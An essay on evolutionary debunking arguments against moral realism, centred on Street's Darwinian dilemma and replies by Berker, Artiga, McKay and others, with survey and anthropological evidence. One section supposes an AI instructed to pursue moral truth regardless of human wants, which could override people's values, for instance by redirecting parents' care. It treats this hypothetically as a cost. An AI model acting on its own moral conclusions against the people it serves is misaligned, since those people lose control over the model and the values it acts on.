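# Evolutionary debunking arguments and the distance between human values and moral truth

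## Moral realism, evolved values and AI aimed at moral truth

Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the premise that natural selection, which favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, shaped what people care about. The conclusion is that people have no grounds for thinking that their moral beliefs match a moral truth that exists independently of them. The philosopher Sharon Street gave the best-known version, the Darwinian dilemma, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006).

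Creatures that took kinship as a reason to help left descendants, while any that took it as a reason to harm would have attacked their own offspring and soon died out, along with their values. This history partly explains why most people today think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. But the explanation works equally well whether or not they really owe their children more.

If there is a moral truth independent of anything humans think or feel, how far from it should we expect human values to be? The answer has some practical importance because the builders of a powerful AI could in principle instruct it to do whatever is morally right, regardless of what humans want. Such a system would act much like a very good person if human values are close to moral truth, but if they are far from it, the system could follow its instruction perfectly and produce a world that no human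 would recognise as good.

The question tends to blur because "morality" has two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes as empirical and normative. In the empirical sense, morality is a set of facts about human beings: they make moral judgements, feel guilt and sympathy, and have intuitions about fairness. A biologist who explains how morality evolved is explaining these facts. In the normative sense, morality is however people ought to live. Someone who asks whether morality requires large sacrifices for distant strangers is asking about this second sense, and every moral code that has ever existed might be wrong about it. Evolution explains a good deal about morality in the empirical sense, but it is hard to work out what that implies about morality in the normative sense.

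### Stance-independence

Moral realism is, roughly, the view that there are moral facts and that people can be wrong about them. That is too rough to be of much use, since plenty of people who reject realism agree that moral mistakes happen. Street works with a stricter definition. She groups together what she calls evaluative attitudes: desires, feelings of approval and disapproval, the unreflective sense that a situation demands some response, and judgements about what is good, right or a reason for doing something. A realist, for her, believes that at least some truths about value hold independently of all these attitudes. (Her subject is value in general, including each person's reasons to look after herself. Moral truth is one part of it.)

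Realists claim that moral truths are independent of attitudes in a specific sense, which Street illustrates with Hitler. They accept that Hitler's moral depravity depends on his own attitudes, because he would not have been depraved had he valued peace and universal human rights instead of dictatorial power and genocide. But they deny that it depends on anyone's opinion of it. Given what he valued, they hold, he would still have been depraved if the whole world had admired him and had continued to do so after long reflection. Street calls such truths stance-independent, a term borrowed from the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, meaning that they are true whatever attitudes anyone holds toward them or would hold on reflection.

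In *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, Shafer-Landau (2012) includes the same condition in a three-part definition of moral realism. On this definition, sincere moral judgements express beliefs rather than desire-like states, some of those beliefs are true, and the true ones are not made true by anyone's attitudes.

Realists and their more sophisticated opponents disagree about whether moral truth depends on what people would judge on reflection. Consider a man who thinks that belonging to another group is a reason for treating someone worse. A constructivist, who rejects realism, can still call him mistaken. On one constructivist view, what he has reason to do depends on the judgements he would hold in reflective equilibrium, the state people reach when they have adjusted their judgements and principles until they fit together. If his prejudice would not survive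 that process, he is mistaken by a standard that his own attitudes set. If it would survive, the constructivist has to say that he is making no mistake, while a realist can still say that he is.

### Robust realism and its rivals

Robust realism is the view that there are stance-independent moral truths that do not reduce to natural facts and have no causal effects. Street calls this view non-naturalism and associates it with Thomas Nagel, Ronald Dworkin, T. M. Scanlon and Shafer-Landau, though she adds that most of them might resist the label. A robust realist holds, for example, that the wrongness of cruelty is distinct from any fact about pain, brains or social rules.

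Naturalist realists think that moral facts are natural facts, much as water is H2O, and that they can therefore cause things. Street draws a distinction that other philosophers often leave out, based on what would happen to this identity if people's attitudes were completely different. Her example is Peter Railton's proposal that, roughly, what is good for a person is whatever she would desire to desire if she had full information. Suppose that Ann, fully informed, would desire to desire a long life. On Railton's view, a long life is then part of Ann's good, but it would stop being so if her attitudes changed enough. The fact about Ann's good is natural, but it depends on her attitudes, so Street counts Railton's view as antirealist. A naturalist realist in Street's sense would say that a long life remains good for Ann even if she cares nothing for it and would still care nothing for it however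 much she learned.

Street also denies that realism can be established by stipulating what "good" means. One could stipulate that "good" refers to whatever people's actual, present attitudes pick out, so that those things would have been good even if people had felt differently. But another community with different attitudes could make the same stipulation. Each would then speak truly in its own sense of "good", and they would not be disagreeing. Neither would be mistaken, whereas realism requires a fact about which of them is right.

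Antirealism, in Street's sense, is the view that all evaluative truths depend on someone's evaluative attitudes. Evolution poses no special difficulty for this view. Natural selection helped to supply the attitudes on which the truths depend, so one would expect the two to match broadly. Evolution is a greater problem for naturalist realists, but if moral facts have effects, they have at least some prospect of explaining causally how people came to know those facts, though Street thinks the prospect is poor. Robust realists cannot give such an explanation, because they hold that moral facts cause nothing, and such facts cannot have shaped anybody's brain. A large gap between human values and moral truth is therefore easiest to imagine and hardest to rule out under robust realism, which is the position at issue here.

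### How many philosophers accept it

Many philosophers hold this view. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed academic philosophers in the autumn of 2020, and 1,785 of them completed the questionnaire. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% of the 1,719 who answered the question on metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Of the 1,024 who answered a more detailed question, 27% favoured non-naturalism, 32% naturalist realism, 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism (the view that moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts) and 5% error theory (the view that ordinary moral claims are all untrue). People could pick more than one answer, and 24% picked only non-naturalism.

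Most philosophers in the survey are moral realists, but only about a quarter hold the kind of realism at issue here. The larger figure probably also overstates belief in stance-independent truth. *Beyond minimalism* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2025) describes an influential definition that counts a theory as realist if it takes moral claims literally and treats some of them as true, which includes some forms of relativism. Gonzalez-Cabrera thinks this shows that the definition is too weak and that realism has to include objectivity. Nobody can tell which definition the respondents had in mind. Some of the 32% may also hold views like Railton's, which Street would classify as antirealist.

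Sampling is a smaller worry. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 23% completed the survey. When they corrected for gender and area of specialisation, the realist share (now counting people who skipped the question in the total) fell only from 59.8% to 57.7%, and support for non-naturalism barely changed. The share of philosophers who accept realism is not the probability that it is true, but someone with no settled opinion in metaethics would have a hard time justifying a credence in robust realism close to zero.

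### Telling an AI to follow moral truth

A realist AI target is an instruction to an AI to do what is morally right or best, regardless of what humans want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed such instructions. The designers would leave the AI to work out what is right, hoping it would do so better than they can, so they would not need to supply a finished list of moral rules. This has an obvious appeal for anyone who thinks people in the past were badly wrong about slavery and suspects people today are badly wrong about something else.

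The natural alternative is extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further. This can differ sharply from what they want now. A thirsty woman may want to drink from a well without knowing the water is poisonous, and an AI acting on her extrapolated volition would stop her. It would still be serving *her* values, corrected for errors of fact and reasoning.

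To a constructivist of the kind described above, the two instructions are nearly equivalent, because moral truth is whatever people's attitudes would support after reflection. The remaining problems are whose attitudes count and how to combine them. Under robust realism, moral truth doesn't depend on people's attitudes, so the two instructions could lead to different actions. Suppose, for illustration, that parents owe no more to their own children than to strangers, and that no parent could come to feel this, however much she learned. An AI that followed extrapolated volition would leave parental favouritism alone, while an AI aimed at moral truth would work against it, moving care and money from each family's children to whichever children needed them most.

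The parents in this story lose something even though the AI is, by hypothesis, right. This loss is called an alienation cost, which is what people lose when an AI, or anything else, runs the world on values they could not care about even if fully informed. It doesn't include the dismay people feel at a reform and get over once they understand it. Ann is another case, because if a genuine naturalist realist were right about her, an AI could prolong her life forever for her own good and she would never see the point.

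### What a debunking argument does

None of this would be very troubling without some reason to suspect that moral truth and human values differ. Debunking arguments are supposed to provide that reason. A debunking argument is an argument that the causes of a belief give no reason to think it is true.

The philosopher Richard Joyce, who has pressed the argument against moral beliefs, illustrates it with a woman who believes that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. She then discovers that someone once slipped her a pill that makes people believe exactly this. If the pill is the only reason she has the belief, she should stop relying on the belief. It is true, and she has learned nothing to suggest otherwise. But she has learned that her confidence came from a source with no connection to what happened in 1815, since a different pill would have left her just as confident that Napoleon won.

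Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, call her discovery an undercutting defeater: information that removes the support for a belief without showing it false. Evidence that a belief *is* false works differently. Had she instead found a trustworthy eyewitness report of a French victory, she would have had a reason to think that Napoleon won. After learning about the pill she has no reason to think anything about Waterloo until she opens a history book. (Whether ethics has anything like a history book, a source that the same causes did not shape, is one of the main things that philosophers in this debate disagree about.)

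Katia Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* summarises the evolutionary version as the claim that people believe what they do just because they evolved to, so they are not justified in believing it. Natural selection plays the role of the belief-inducing pill. This argument requires more of its proponents than the old sceptical worry that everything might be a dream, since a sceptic only has to point to a possibility of error that nobody has eliminated. *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* (2014) contrasts the sceptic with an optometrist. If an optometrist tells a patient that her eyes are misleading her, the patient can fairly ask for evidence that something is actually wrong. Debunkers must also provide such evidence, and they offer evolutionary history, so their argument can be no stronger than the biology behind it.

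Even a successful undercutting argument does not show that human values are far from moral truth. The woman who took the pill had an unsupported belief about Waterloo, but it was true. To conclude that our values are probably wrong, we need a further premise. Street's is that there are so many logically possible sets of values that we would be very unlikely to land on the true one by chance. To conclude that our values are wrong by a long way, we need another premise about how the possible moral truths are spread out and how likely each one is.

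Street concludes that realism is false. She thinks realists must either accept bad science or conclude that people are hopelessly ignorant of right and wrong, which she calls far-fetched. In her view, value arose when creatures began to value things. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. Her paper does not discuss AI, and if she is right, there is no distant moral truth for an AI to find. Anyone who uses her argument to support fears of an alien morality has to keep robust realism and accept the scepticism that she took as a reason to reject realism.

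## Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street argues that if human values evolved in roughly the way she supposes, realists about value have to choose between two bad options. She doubts the details of her evolutionary story but thinks its outline is secure enough to support the argument. Critics dispute even the outline, but the philosophical steps are easier to follow if we grant it for now.

### From inherited tendencies to moral judgements

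Street lists six judgements that people accept across very different times and cultures. Most people think, for example, that they have a reason to do what would help them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should treat well anyone who has treated them well. They also admire altruists and think that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish whoever did it. Street then reverses every item on the list, which produces judgements that are logically possible but that hardly anyone makes. People could have thought that they owed more to strangers than to their children, or that kindness was a reason to injure whoever had shown it. They could have condemned altruists and sought out the company of anyone who had hurt them on purpose.

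Evolutionary biology offers an explanation. Creatures that valued their own survival left more descendants, for obvious reasons. The partiality of parents fits the theory of kin selection, which says that a gene that disposes an animal to help its relatives can spread because they are likely to carry copies of it. Returning kindness and punishing harm fit the theory of reciprocal altruism, which says that helping non-relatives is advantageous if they tend to help back. Street treats the pattern as evidence that selection influenced human values, because if the reversed judgements had been the common ones, that would have strongly suggested that selection had little influence. She also points to chimpanzees, which seem to feel at some basic level that another chimpanzee's help with food, grooming or rank calls for help in return.

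Natural selection can't have acted on moral beliefs directly. It acts only on differences that parents pass on through their genes, and the belief that one ought to return favours probably depends far more on culture and upbringing. Animals were also caring for their young long before any of them could form a belief about reasons. So Street holds that selection acted on what she calls basic evaluative tendencies, which are wordless, unreflective urges to experience something as called for. A bird may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks, and a chimpanzee may feel that a threat to its infant calls for defence. Such tendencies were probably heritable for most of our evolutionary history. When our ancestors later acquired language and the ability to question their own impulses, they built their judgements about reasons on these tendencies.

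This leaves people free to reject an inherited tendency, and Street thinks selection may above all have made humans flexible about what they value. Her argument requires only that if the basic tendencies had been very different, people's considered judgements would also have been different, in loosely corresponding ways. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, males would often have felt that the situation demanded killing another male's offspring, and the mothers would not have held it against them. If humans had been more like bonobos, sex with all kinds of partners would have seemed called for in all kinds of circumstances. If they had been more like social insects, they would have devoted themselves to the community and valued their own survival only so far as it was useful to everyone else. The insect case is perhaps the most instructive because such creatures need not be cruel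 or stupid, and they could argue about ethics for centuries and presumably still conclude that the human attachment to one's own life is a vice.

### If selection had no connection with moral truth

A realist who accepts all this has to say how the selective pressures that shaped our values relate to the moral truths that hold independently of those values. One option is to deny any relation.

If natural selection had nothing to do with the truth, Street argues, letting it shape our judgements was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, regardless of where the sailor wants to go. The wind and tides might now and then carry a boat to Bermuda, and selection might likewise have pushed people towards a true judgement, but only by luck. The luck would have to be extraordinary, she argues, because creatures could logically make so many different judgements. They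 could think that infanticide is praiseworthy, that plants are more valuable than human beings, or that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Most of our judgements would therefore, in all likelihood, be mistaken.

The number of possible moral truths makes a match with our values improbable only if a good many of them deserve to be taken seriously, and a realist may say that nobody should ever have given any credence to the one about purple. Street answers, in a later paper quoted in Berker's *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* (2014), that as a purely conceptual matter the truth "could be anything". She would add that the realist's sense of which candidates are absurd has the same evolutionary history as the rest of his values. That is a fair point against his confidence, but it doesn't show how probable each candidate is.

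A more natural objection is that people have spent thousands of years criticising the values they inherited, and that this reflection may have corrected for the influence of selection. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she denies that it lets anyone stand outside them. A person who reflects on one value has to assess it by others, which she holds fixed at least for the time being. Someone might give up the belief that outsiders matter less because she is convinced that suffering matters equally, whoever suffers, but that conviction has a causal history too. If selection contaminated all the judgements with which people began, then people who reflect are testing contaminated judgements with other contaminated judgements, and Street sees no reason why this should bring anyone closer to the truth.

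The philosopher William FitzPatrick has resisted this. McKay (2023) reports in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* that FitzPatrick thinks careful reflection can become independent of its evolutionary origins, as it has in mathematics. If asked why the Taliban's treatment of girls is wrong, we say that it is cruel and demeaning and deprives them of central human goods. FitzPatrick thinks we believe it is wrong because we have grasped these reasons and seen that they make it wrong, so the moral facts help to explain the belief.

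McKay replies that nobody can begin to reflect on whether an act is wrong without some prior notion of what makes acts wrong, and asks where that notion came from, if not from evolution. He compares this to a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him inaccurate data, and one of them tells him not to worry because he can reflect on the data very carefully. FitzPatrick complains that the comparison assumes that our moral beliefs are mostly rubbish, which is the point at issue. But as McKay points out, it assumes only that the beliefs we start from are suspect, and the debunker has given a reason for suspecting them.

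McKay seems right about this, with one qualification. Cross-checking can sometimes correct bad data, because random errors tend to differ. But the distortion Street describes is systematic, so cross-checking would be like comparing thermometers from one faulty batch, which may all agree and still read ten degrees too high. Her argument therefore depends on how much of our moral judgement selection has distorted. If selection left even a few moral judgements undistorted, reflection could start from those, and some realists have tried to find them.

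Street denies that her argument also undermines science, where people likewise test beliefs against other beliefs. She replies that scientists did not start with beliefs that were mostly mistaken. Our ancestors benefited from noticing fires, predators and cliffs, and we can't explain that benefit without mentioning that those things were actually there. A realist who wants to avoid scepticism needs a comparable explanation for our beliefs about value.

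### If selection favoured true judgements

Street thinks realists do better to say that natural selection and evaluative truth are related. We believe that many of our evaluative judgements are true, and we know that selection pushed us towards many of the same judgements. So much overlap needs an explanation. On the tracking account, selection favoured some judgements because they were true. Ancestors who could recognise what they had reason to do fared better than those who could not, much as fast cheetahs fared better than slow ones.

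This is a scientific hypothesis about how humans evolved, so it has to compete with others. It is also an odd claim for a robust realist, who holds that moral facts cause nothing, because it implies that those facts affected which of our ancestors survived.

Street's rival hypothesis is the adaptive link account, on which selection favoured evaluative judgements for the behaviour they produced, whether or not they were true. Organisms have many mechanisms that link a circumstance to a useful response. A hand jerks back from a hot surface, for example, and a Venus flytrap closes on an insect. The judgement that a favour is a reason to return it links being helped to helping back by making the response feel called for. Street distinguishes the ability to detect who has helped, which needs to be accurate, from the disposition to respond in a certain way, which only needs to be advantageous.

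Street argues that the adaptive link account is better than the tracking account in three ways. The first is that it is more parsimonious. Both accounts involve judgements, behaviour and reproductive success, but only the tracking account adds independent evaluative truths.

The adaptive link account is also clearer than the tracking account. True beliefs are not more useful than false ones on every subject, though the tracking account seems plausible at first because we assume they are. Most animals have no use for truths about electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and an organ for detecting them would waste energy. Knowing about a fire is useful because fires burn. Irreducible truths about reasons can't injure anyone, so the realist still has to explain why recognising them would have helped anyone to survive.

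Finally, Street argues that the adaptive link account explains more of what we observe. It explains why people value survival and their children, and why nobody thinks we have reason to scream at purple things, since that judgement would have been useless or harmful. Defenders of the tracking account can say only that the first judgements are true and the last is false. They must also accept a remarkable coincidence, because the judgements they call true are just those we would expect if selection had favoured judgements only for their effects on behaviour. They have more difficulty with the deep human tendency to think that we have reason to treat members of an out-group worse than members of our own. On the adaptive link account, this tendency spread because it directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. Defenders of tracking can't explain this judgement by its truth,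 since many people now think it is false.

He might reply that we tracked the truth later, when we came to reject the tendency. But Street can explain that too, since people often reject an inherited tendency because it conflicts with their other judgements, and this can happen whether or not any of the judgements are true.

The demand for a mechanism is the most damaging of these considerations to robust realism, because it would remain even if the tracking account were simple and fitted every case. Parsimony is more open to dispute. *Scientific Unity in Street's Darwinian Dilemma* offers realists the reply that a theory can also be simple by explaining more things in the same way. Realists can use tracking to explain both moral attitudes and attitudes about what to believe, while some antirealists need a different account for each. This may be a problem for those antirealists, but it is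 less clearly a problem for Street, who thinks that her dilemma extends to reasons for belief. Unity also does little to support a theory if half of the theory has no mechanism.

The adaptive link account also has gaps. Berker observes that it works best for judgements that someone has conclusive reason to act, because these plausibly come with a motive. It is harder to see what behaviour goes with the judgement that an act is permitted but not required, or that some reason exists but is heavily outweighed. He also wonders why evolution produced judgements at all, when motives alone would have taken fewer resources. Street suggests that judgement is far more flexible than reflex. Berker grants that the mechanisms she describes may well belong in a fuller explanation, but says that explanation will not be so simple. Nothing about these gaps suggests that independent moral truths would fill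 them.

### Artiga's defence of tracking

Artiga's *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015) is the most direct attempt to save the tracking account. Artiga argues only that the usual objections fail to rule it out. He does not try to show that it is true, which would require defending realism itself.

On parsimony, Artiga points out that the dilemma is supposed to show what follows *if* realism is true. Anyone who makes the argument has already assumed that moral facts exist, so they can't then count those facts against realism a second time. In his example, someone might doubt that angels exist because a world without them is simpler. If they add that our beliefs about angels probably don't track angels, because a world in which they did would be less simple, they are repeating the same argument.

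This is partly right, because the existence of moral facts is not an extra assumption at this stage. But the tracking account also requires that these facts affected who reproduced. That claim needs its own evidence, just as someone who already believes in numbers would still need evidence that the number seven helped anyone's ancestors survive.

On the missing mechanism, Artiga answers that philosophers were arguing about whether moral facts have effects long before Street, and that realists have several replies. Naturalists can say that moral facts consist of natural facts, which plainly have effects. Shafer-Landau doesn't think moral properties reduce to natural ones, but he holds that they inherit causal powers from the natural properties that constitute them. Artiga says Street would have to refute all of these views before she could rely on the objection. But all of these replies attribute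 effects to moral facts, which robust realists by definition cannot do.

Artiga's most original argument is that the tracking and adaptive link accounts are compatible. He draws on a family of theories about how biological signals come to represent things. Cockroaches and crickets have fine hairs at the rear of the abdomen that respond to moving air. When air moves in the way it usually does as a predator approaches, nerve cells fire and the insect flees in the opposite direction. To explain why this system evolved, we have to mention both that the signal coincided with a predator often enough and that the insect reacted by fleeing. An accurate signal that led to no action would have been useless. Artiga therefore argues that it is unfair to reject the tracking account on the ground that true moral judgements would not have helped anyone by themselves. The same reasoning would count against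 every representational system in nature. Moral judgements might have spread both because they were accurate and because of what people did as a result.

Artiga is right that the tracking and adaptive link explanations *can* both be true, but the cricket example also shows what that requires. If there had been no predators, fleeing from puffs of air would have wasted the crickets' effort. But a parent who judges that she ought to feed her hungry child would spread her genes just as well if the hunger and kinship were the same and there were no moral fact. She has to detect the hunger, which is an ordinary natural fact of the kind Street accepts our ancestors tracked. The hunger plays the same role here as the predator does for the cricket, and the moral fact adds nothing to the explanation. A naturalist can reply that the moral fact *is* some such natural fact. For robust realists, Artiga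 has shown that tracking is logically compatible with adaptive links, but he has given them no reason to believe that it happened.

### Whether the realist is forced to accept tracking

Street's dilemma works only if realists who believe in a relation between selection and moral truth have no alternative to the tracking account, and she argues that they have none. Realists hold that moral truths are independent of our attitudes. Street thinks they can therefore admit that selection deeply influenced those attitudes, without regarding it as a distortion, only by saying that selection tracked the truths. Anyone who gives up the tracking account must hold that selection pushed us away from the truth or in directions unrelated to it, in which case our attitudes would match the truth only by luck.

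Berker argues that Street equivocates in this step between two senses of "tracking account". In the broad sense, such an account says only that selection tended to make our judgements match the moral truth. In the narrow sense, it adds that selection did this *because* true judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce. Street's scientific objections apply to the narrow claim, but her argument that realists have no alternative to tracking supports only the broad one, which leaves open why the match came about.

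Berker's diagnosis looks correct, and an example that Street herself discusses helps to show why. People's beliefs about stars match the facts fairly well, but not because having true beliefs about the interiors of stars helped our ancestors to reproduce. A realist might say that moral insight is likewise a by-product of some other ability that selection did favour.

Street's response is to ask about this other ability. If its evolution had nothing to do with moral truth, then a sophisticated capacity for grasping such truths arose by accident, which she finds about as likely as the human eye arising as a side effect of something unrelated. If it did have something to do with moral truth, the comparison with astrophysics suggests how. Astrophysics extends a more basic ability to find out about physical surroundings, so moral insight would have to extend a more basic ability to grasp moral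 truths, and the realist must explain how that one evolved. (*Dehorning the Darwinian dilemma for normative realism* nevertheless defends a by-product view, arguing that it makes realism compatible with evolution.)

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks humans have a special faculty for perceiving moral facts, but it does not close the gap that Berker found. Judgements might match the truth even if no ancestor perceived it, as long as whatever made the judgements useful is suitably connected to whatever makes them true. Many realists now prefer third-factor replies, which try to supply this connection.

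### Naturalist realists

Naturalists, unlike robust realists, can at least appeal to moral facts that have effects. Street supposes, for the sake of argument, that everyone agrees which natural facts are the moral facts. Evolution could then explain how people came to track them, just as it explains how people came to track cliffs.

Street asks how naturalists discovered which natural facts are the moral facts. Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink, two leading naturalists, say that we have to work this out from our best moral theory, which we develop by starting from the moral judgements we already make. For instance, we are sure that Hitler was depraved, so we look at his psychology and conclude that depravity is roughly having a mind like his in certain respects. We need further moral judgements to decide which respects matter. All these judgements come from the stock that natural selection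 shaped.

The same dilemma therefore applies to claims that goodness or depravity is identical with one natural fact and not another. If selection had no connection with the truth of such claims, for all we know we have been tracking the wrong natural facts. If selection favoured people who got the claims right, we need to know how this helped them. Street finds this second option even less credible than the original tracking account, because facts about what goodness is identical with are so esoteric. The naturalist can explain how our ancestors recognised their own children, but that does not explain how they could have known that kinship is relevant to what is good.

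A naturalist could avoid the problem by letting our actual attitudes fix what "good" refers to. Street doesn't count this as realism, because reflective lions could do the same and truly say, in their sense of "good", that it is good to kill a rival's cubs. The view escapes the dilemma only by giving up the claim that created it, that moral truth is independent of our attitudes.

Berker suggests that if realism is just the denial that value depends on attitudes, hardly any naturalists are targets of Street's argument. Most naturalists base value on desires or on pleasure and pain, which Street herself takes to involve evaluative attitudes. Preference utilitarianism, on which people ought to do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences, would then be a form of antirealism. Berker thinks that Street in effect avoids this result by also asking what makes the general principle true. If we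 ought to satisfy preferences whatever anyone's attitudes to that principle, the view is realist. But this test also makes realists of David Lewis and Bernard Williams, whom Street counts as allies, and Berker doubts that anyone else has defended antirealism in so strong a sense without denying that there are any truths about value. Robust realists are targets on either reading.

### How antirealism escapes

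Antirealists also say that natural selection and evaluative truth are related, but they reverse the order of dependence. A realist who accepts tracking says that breaking one's bones was bad all along and that selection made us able to notice. An antirealist says that selection made us regard broken bones as bad, and that they are bad because this judgement survives scrutiny in the light of our other values. Both explain why the truth about broken bones is so close to what an evolutionary biologist would predict we believe. But the antirealist makes no biological claim of her own. She can accept the adaptive link account, or whatever scientists eventually replace it with, because her view doesn't depend on how we came to have our attitudes.

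Berker argues that antirealism does not fully escape the dilemma. On the version that Street came to prefer, a person's reasons for action depend on that person's own judgements. This explains why a woman would be mostly right about her own reasons, but not why she would be right about her neighbour's, which depend on his attitudes and not on hers. She could ask him what he values and use Street's theory to work out his reasons. But then she has to know that the theory is true, and natural selection may have contaminated her grounds for believing it.

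Street replies by imagining an alien investigator who makes evaluative judgements but has values entirely unlike ours. The alien could arrive at antirealism through the same considerations, including the Darwinian dilemma itself. If so, antirealism does not rest on specifically human values, and the history of those values can't undermine it.

Berker is not convinced, because antirealism has consequences that an investigator might reject because of her values. It seems to imply that if Caligula valued torture for fun and his values were perfectly coherent, he would have conclusive reason to torture people. An alien who was more certain that this is false than of anything else about value would have no reason to accept Street's conclusion. Street has written an article to make the implication easier to accept, which suggests that she too thinks it counts against her argument. Berker appears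 to be right that deciding how much it counts requires evaluative judgement. But this shows only that antirealists share some of the difficulty, and realists still face it.

Berker also notices that Street calls the sceptical option implausible but never argues against it. So even if every other step succeeds, the dilemma supports only the conclusion that either antirealism is true or there are independent truths about value that we are in no position to know. Someone who finds antirealism incredible could consistently accept the second alternative. Most realists would regard that outcome as a heavy defeat, since they want there to be moral knowledge as well as moral truth.

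Street also thinks that her argument does not depend on natural selection. Any causal explanation of human values will do, provided that the causes influenced our values enough to make scepticism a threat and that the explanation is scientifically better than the claim that our values came from tracking the truth. A realist who showed that culture had shaped our values far more than natural selection did would still have to explain why culture would have led people towards independent moral truths.

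## How much of moral judgement natural selection explains

Street's dilemma begins with a claim about human history that critics dispute. "Morality evolved" can mean at least three things. It can mean that natural selection gave people the capacity to make moral judgements, to think of an act as wrong and not just unpleasant or unwise. It can mean that selection gave them certain emotional tendencies, such as tenderness towards their children and anger at cheats. Or it can mean that selection fixed the content of particular judgements, such as that cheating is wrong.

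Natural selection could explain the capacity for moral judgement, the emotional tendencies that influence it, or the content of people's judgements, and any of these explanations could be true without the others. The capacity might be an adaptation even if selection explains the content of moral judgements no more than it explains the content of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows that moral judgement might be a side effect of general intelligence, while evolved emotions influenced what people judged from the start. Joyce's debunking argument depends on the claim that the capacity is an adaptation. Street's depends on the claim that evolved emotional tendencies influenced the content, though she doesn't think selection fully determined it.

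### The capacity for moral judgement

Joyce proposed in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that moral judgement evolved as a defence against temptation. Our ancestors gained by cooperating, but the gains were usually distant, while the rewards of cheating were immediate. A hunter who merely wanted to share his meat might have been less willing when he was hungry. A hunter who thought he *had* to share it would have felt guilty about keeping it and been less inclined to reconsider. He would also have been a more attractive partner if his neighbours could tell that he thought this way. Joyce thinks this required language and a concept of obligation as well as feelings. His explanation doesn't depend on any moral judgement being true, and he concludes that we should be sceptical about morality altogether.

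*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* is a detailed attack on both Joyce's history and Street's. One objection to Joyce is that temptation is not specifically a moral problem. People who failed to store food for the winter also paid heavily for giving in to it, so by the same reasoning selection should have produced special thoughts about prudence and about what the evidence shows. Scepticism would then spread to those thoughts too. Joyce can't welcome this, because his own argument relies on judgements about what the evidence shows. (Street can, since she rejects realism about reasons of every kind.)

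Joyce also relied on the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who found that American children of about three already distinguish moral rules from conventions. They treat rules against hurting people as more serious, and as binding even if a teacher says otherwise. Later work made the distinction look much less universal. Indians moralised matters of food and clothing that Americans treated as convention. In one experiment, Brazilians judged it immoral to have sex with a shop-bought chicken carcass before cooking it, whereas Americans were disgusted but thought it only unconventional. Some researchers found that people acquire the distinction only in their late teens. Brain imaging studies have not identified any region that is active in all moral judgements and only in those.

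These findings count against the idea of a specialised moral faculty with a fixed subject matter. They also suggest that much of what people moralise has little to do with stopping hunters from cheating. They are weaker evidence against the modest claim that people everywhere moralise *something*, because the Brazilians and the Americans both distinguished immoral acts from odd ones, though they differed over which acts were which.

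Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, adds that there was a simpler way for cooperation to evolve. Robert Frank had argued that guilt and similar emotions can keep people honest by themselves, and that blushing and other symptoms are hard to fake, so they show others whom to trust. Evolution tends to reuse existing traits, and these emotions are much older than moral concepts. Isserow also finds a tension in Joyce's chronology. Joyce thinks moral judgement requires language, but creatures that could talk to one another must already have been cooperating a good deal. Moral judgement might still have helped them cooperate in more demanding ways, but someone would have to show that they needed it for that.

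### The content of moral judgements

Most scientists who study the subject think culture has shaped the content of moral norms far more than biology has, according to *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*. Attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed within centuries or even decades, much too fast for genetic change. Street can answer that selection shaped only our basic tendencies, which culture and reflection can override.

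But if culture can explain every judgement that doesn't fit the evolutionary account, then the judgements that do fit are weaker evidence for selection. These critics suspect Street of choosing convenient examples. Many people hold beliefs with no obvious reproductive benefit, such as that racism is deplorable, and few people hold some beliefs that would have been advantageous, such as that they may kill their stepchildren.

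Her appeal to kin selection is also less straightforward than it looks. The theory rests on Hamilton's rule, on which selection favours helping a relative when

*rB* − *C* > 0,

where *B* is the benefit to the relative, *C* is the cost to the helper (both in terms of reproduction) and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a parent and child *r* is one half, so selection favours a sacrifice only if the child gains more than twice what the parent loses. When the child would gain less, the same rule predicts conflict between them. So kin selection explains some partiality towards family without explaining a general belief that the interests of relatives matter.

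The models also describe only behaviour, not what the animal thinks. This is a real gap, but Street's argument can survive it if selection worked by giving our ancestors urges that later influenced their thinking. That seems a secure assumption for parental care. It would be very surprising if selection played no part in parents' love for their children, or if that love had no effect on what people think parents owe. It is much less certain how far the same is true of fairness or punishment.

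### Evidence from 60 societies, and then 256

Moral judgements found in every society would be some evidence that natural selection shaped the content of morality. The critics of Joyce and Street doubt that any judgements of much substance are universal. Nearly every society forbids incest, but societies disagree about which relatives count. All societies restrict harm in some way, but some permit harming outsiders, and others permit harming women or disabled people within the group. In economic games played across many cultures, people differ considerably in how much they offer and what they will accept.

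In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse provide evidence on the other side. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they expected people everywhere to approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. To test this, they took a random sample of 60 societies across six regions from a large archive of anthropologists' reports. The archive held at least 1,200 pages on each society, and a trained ethnographer had lived in each for over a year. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether people regarded each behaviour as good or bad.

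"Is It Good to Cooperate?" reports 962 moral verdicts on seven cooperative behaviours, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone.

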